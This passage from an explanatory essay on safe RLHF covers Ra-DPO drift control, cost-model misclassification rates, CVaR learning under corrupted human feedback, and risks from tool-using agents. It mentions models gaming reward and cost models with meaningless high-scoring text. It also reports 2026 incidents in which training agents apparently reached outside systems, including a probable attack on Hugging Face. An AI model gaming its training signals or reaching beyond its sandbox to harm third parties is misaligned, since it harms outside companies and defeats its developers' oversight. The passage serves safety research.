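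The Ra-DPO method compares the probabilities that the old and new models give to each possible next token. It applies a nested risk measure, such as CVaR at every step, to the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities and adds up the results over the answer. An ordinary penalty uses the mean at each step, so it can miss a large change in a few tokens.

Zhang and colleagues report that Ra-DPO limits drift from the starting model while improving performance on three public datasets. Whether this makes a model safer depends on how safe the starting model was. Alpaca-7B, for example, gave harmful answers to about half of Dai and colleagues' evaluation prompts, and it would still do so after training if it did not drift at all.

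### Errors in the cost model

Limits on the average cost, the cost of each answer or the tail of the cost distribution do not prevent a harmful answer that the cost model scores as harmless. This is epistemic risk, the same kind the robot faced after ten trips on route B without a crash.

Dai and colleagues trained one cost model on data from all three rounds. On answers it had not seen, the model correctly classified 85.83 percent as safe or unsafe and identified the more harmful answer in 70.44 percent of pairs. The raters agreed on safety only about two thirds of the time, so part of the model's error reflects disagreement over what counts as harmful.

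A cost model that misclassifies 14 percent of both harmful and harmless answers cannot measure a low rate of harm. If 20 of 1,000 answers were harmful, it would flag about 17 of them and 137 of the harmless ones, giving an estimated harm rate of 15 percent when the true rate is 2 percent. Training would not penalize the roughly three harmful answers it missed.

Training can make these errors more frequent, because the language model learns to produce whatever the reward and cost models score well. Peng and colleagues had to scale the two training signals carefully, partly to stop their model from writing meaningless text that earned good scores. A stricter limit strengthens the incentive to produce such text. Developers therefore need people or an independent model to check the finished system. Dai and colleagues used human raters.

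### Corrupted feedback

Raters can also give false answers on purpose. An agent trained to avoid the worst outcomes is especially vulnerable, because a few false labels can change its estimates of those outcomes. For example, if false labels raise the estimated return by 1 in the worst 5 percent of runs, the estimated mean rises by 0.05, but the CVaR at α = 0.05 rises by 1.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, analyse an agent that maximises CVaR and receives one comparison after each run. An attacker who sees the true answer can reverse up to C of the K comparisons. When the agent knows the transition probabilities, its total shortfall from the best possible CVaR grows at most in proportion to

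(d/κ) × √(K/α) + dC/(κα)

apart from logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Here d is the number of features that determine the reward, and κ measures how clearly people's choices reflect differences in reward. The first term is the price of learning from honest feedback, and the second is the price of the attack. Moving from the mean (α = 1) to α = 0.05 multiplies the first term by about 4.5 and the second by 20.

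If the attacker can reverse a fixed share of all comparisons, C and the second term both grow with K. The bound therefore no longer guarantees that the average shortfall per run will shrink to zero with more training.

Ni and Lai's defence gives less weight to comparisons about unfamiliar kinds of outcome, where one false answer could change the estimate most. The agent sets each weight before it sees the answer, so the attacker cannot use that answer to influence the weight. In experiments with four kinds of attack, this weighting consistently produced a smaller shortfall than equal weights.

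The guarantee requires an upper limit on the number of false answers, which a developer may not know. It also assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features. No such list of features exists for a language model's answers, so the theory is more convincing as evidence of a weakness in tail measures than as protection for a commercial system.

### Agents that use tools

Safe RLHF covers single exchanges, in which a person sends a prompt and the model answers. Dai and colleagues left longer conversations for future work. An agent that can run programs and use the internet adds another risk, because its actions can cause harm before anyone reads its answer. A cost model that scores only the final answer would leave out that harm, just as the bottle-carrying agent's reward left out the broken glass.

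In 2026, developers disclosed that agents in training or testing had reached outside systems. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, published in August, found that OpenAI's own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

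The harm in these cases affected third parties who had not agreed to take part, and it happened before the developers had finished training and testing the agents. Most of the risk factors in the mapping study concern harm to the agent itself, and most constrained methods guarantee a safe policy only at the end of training. Neither these risk factors nor these methods would have accounted for harm to an outside company during an experiment.

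Mistakes in training are harmless only while the training environment is isolated from outside systems, and the more experiments a developer runs, the more reliable that isolation must be. If each run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching an outside system, the developer should expect this to happen about ten times in a million runs, even if the finished agent never attempts it.
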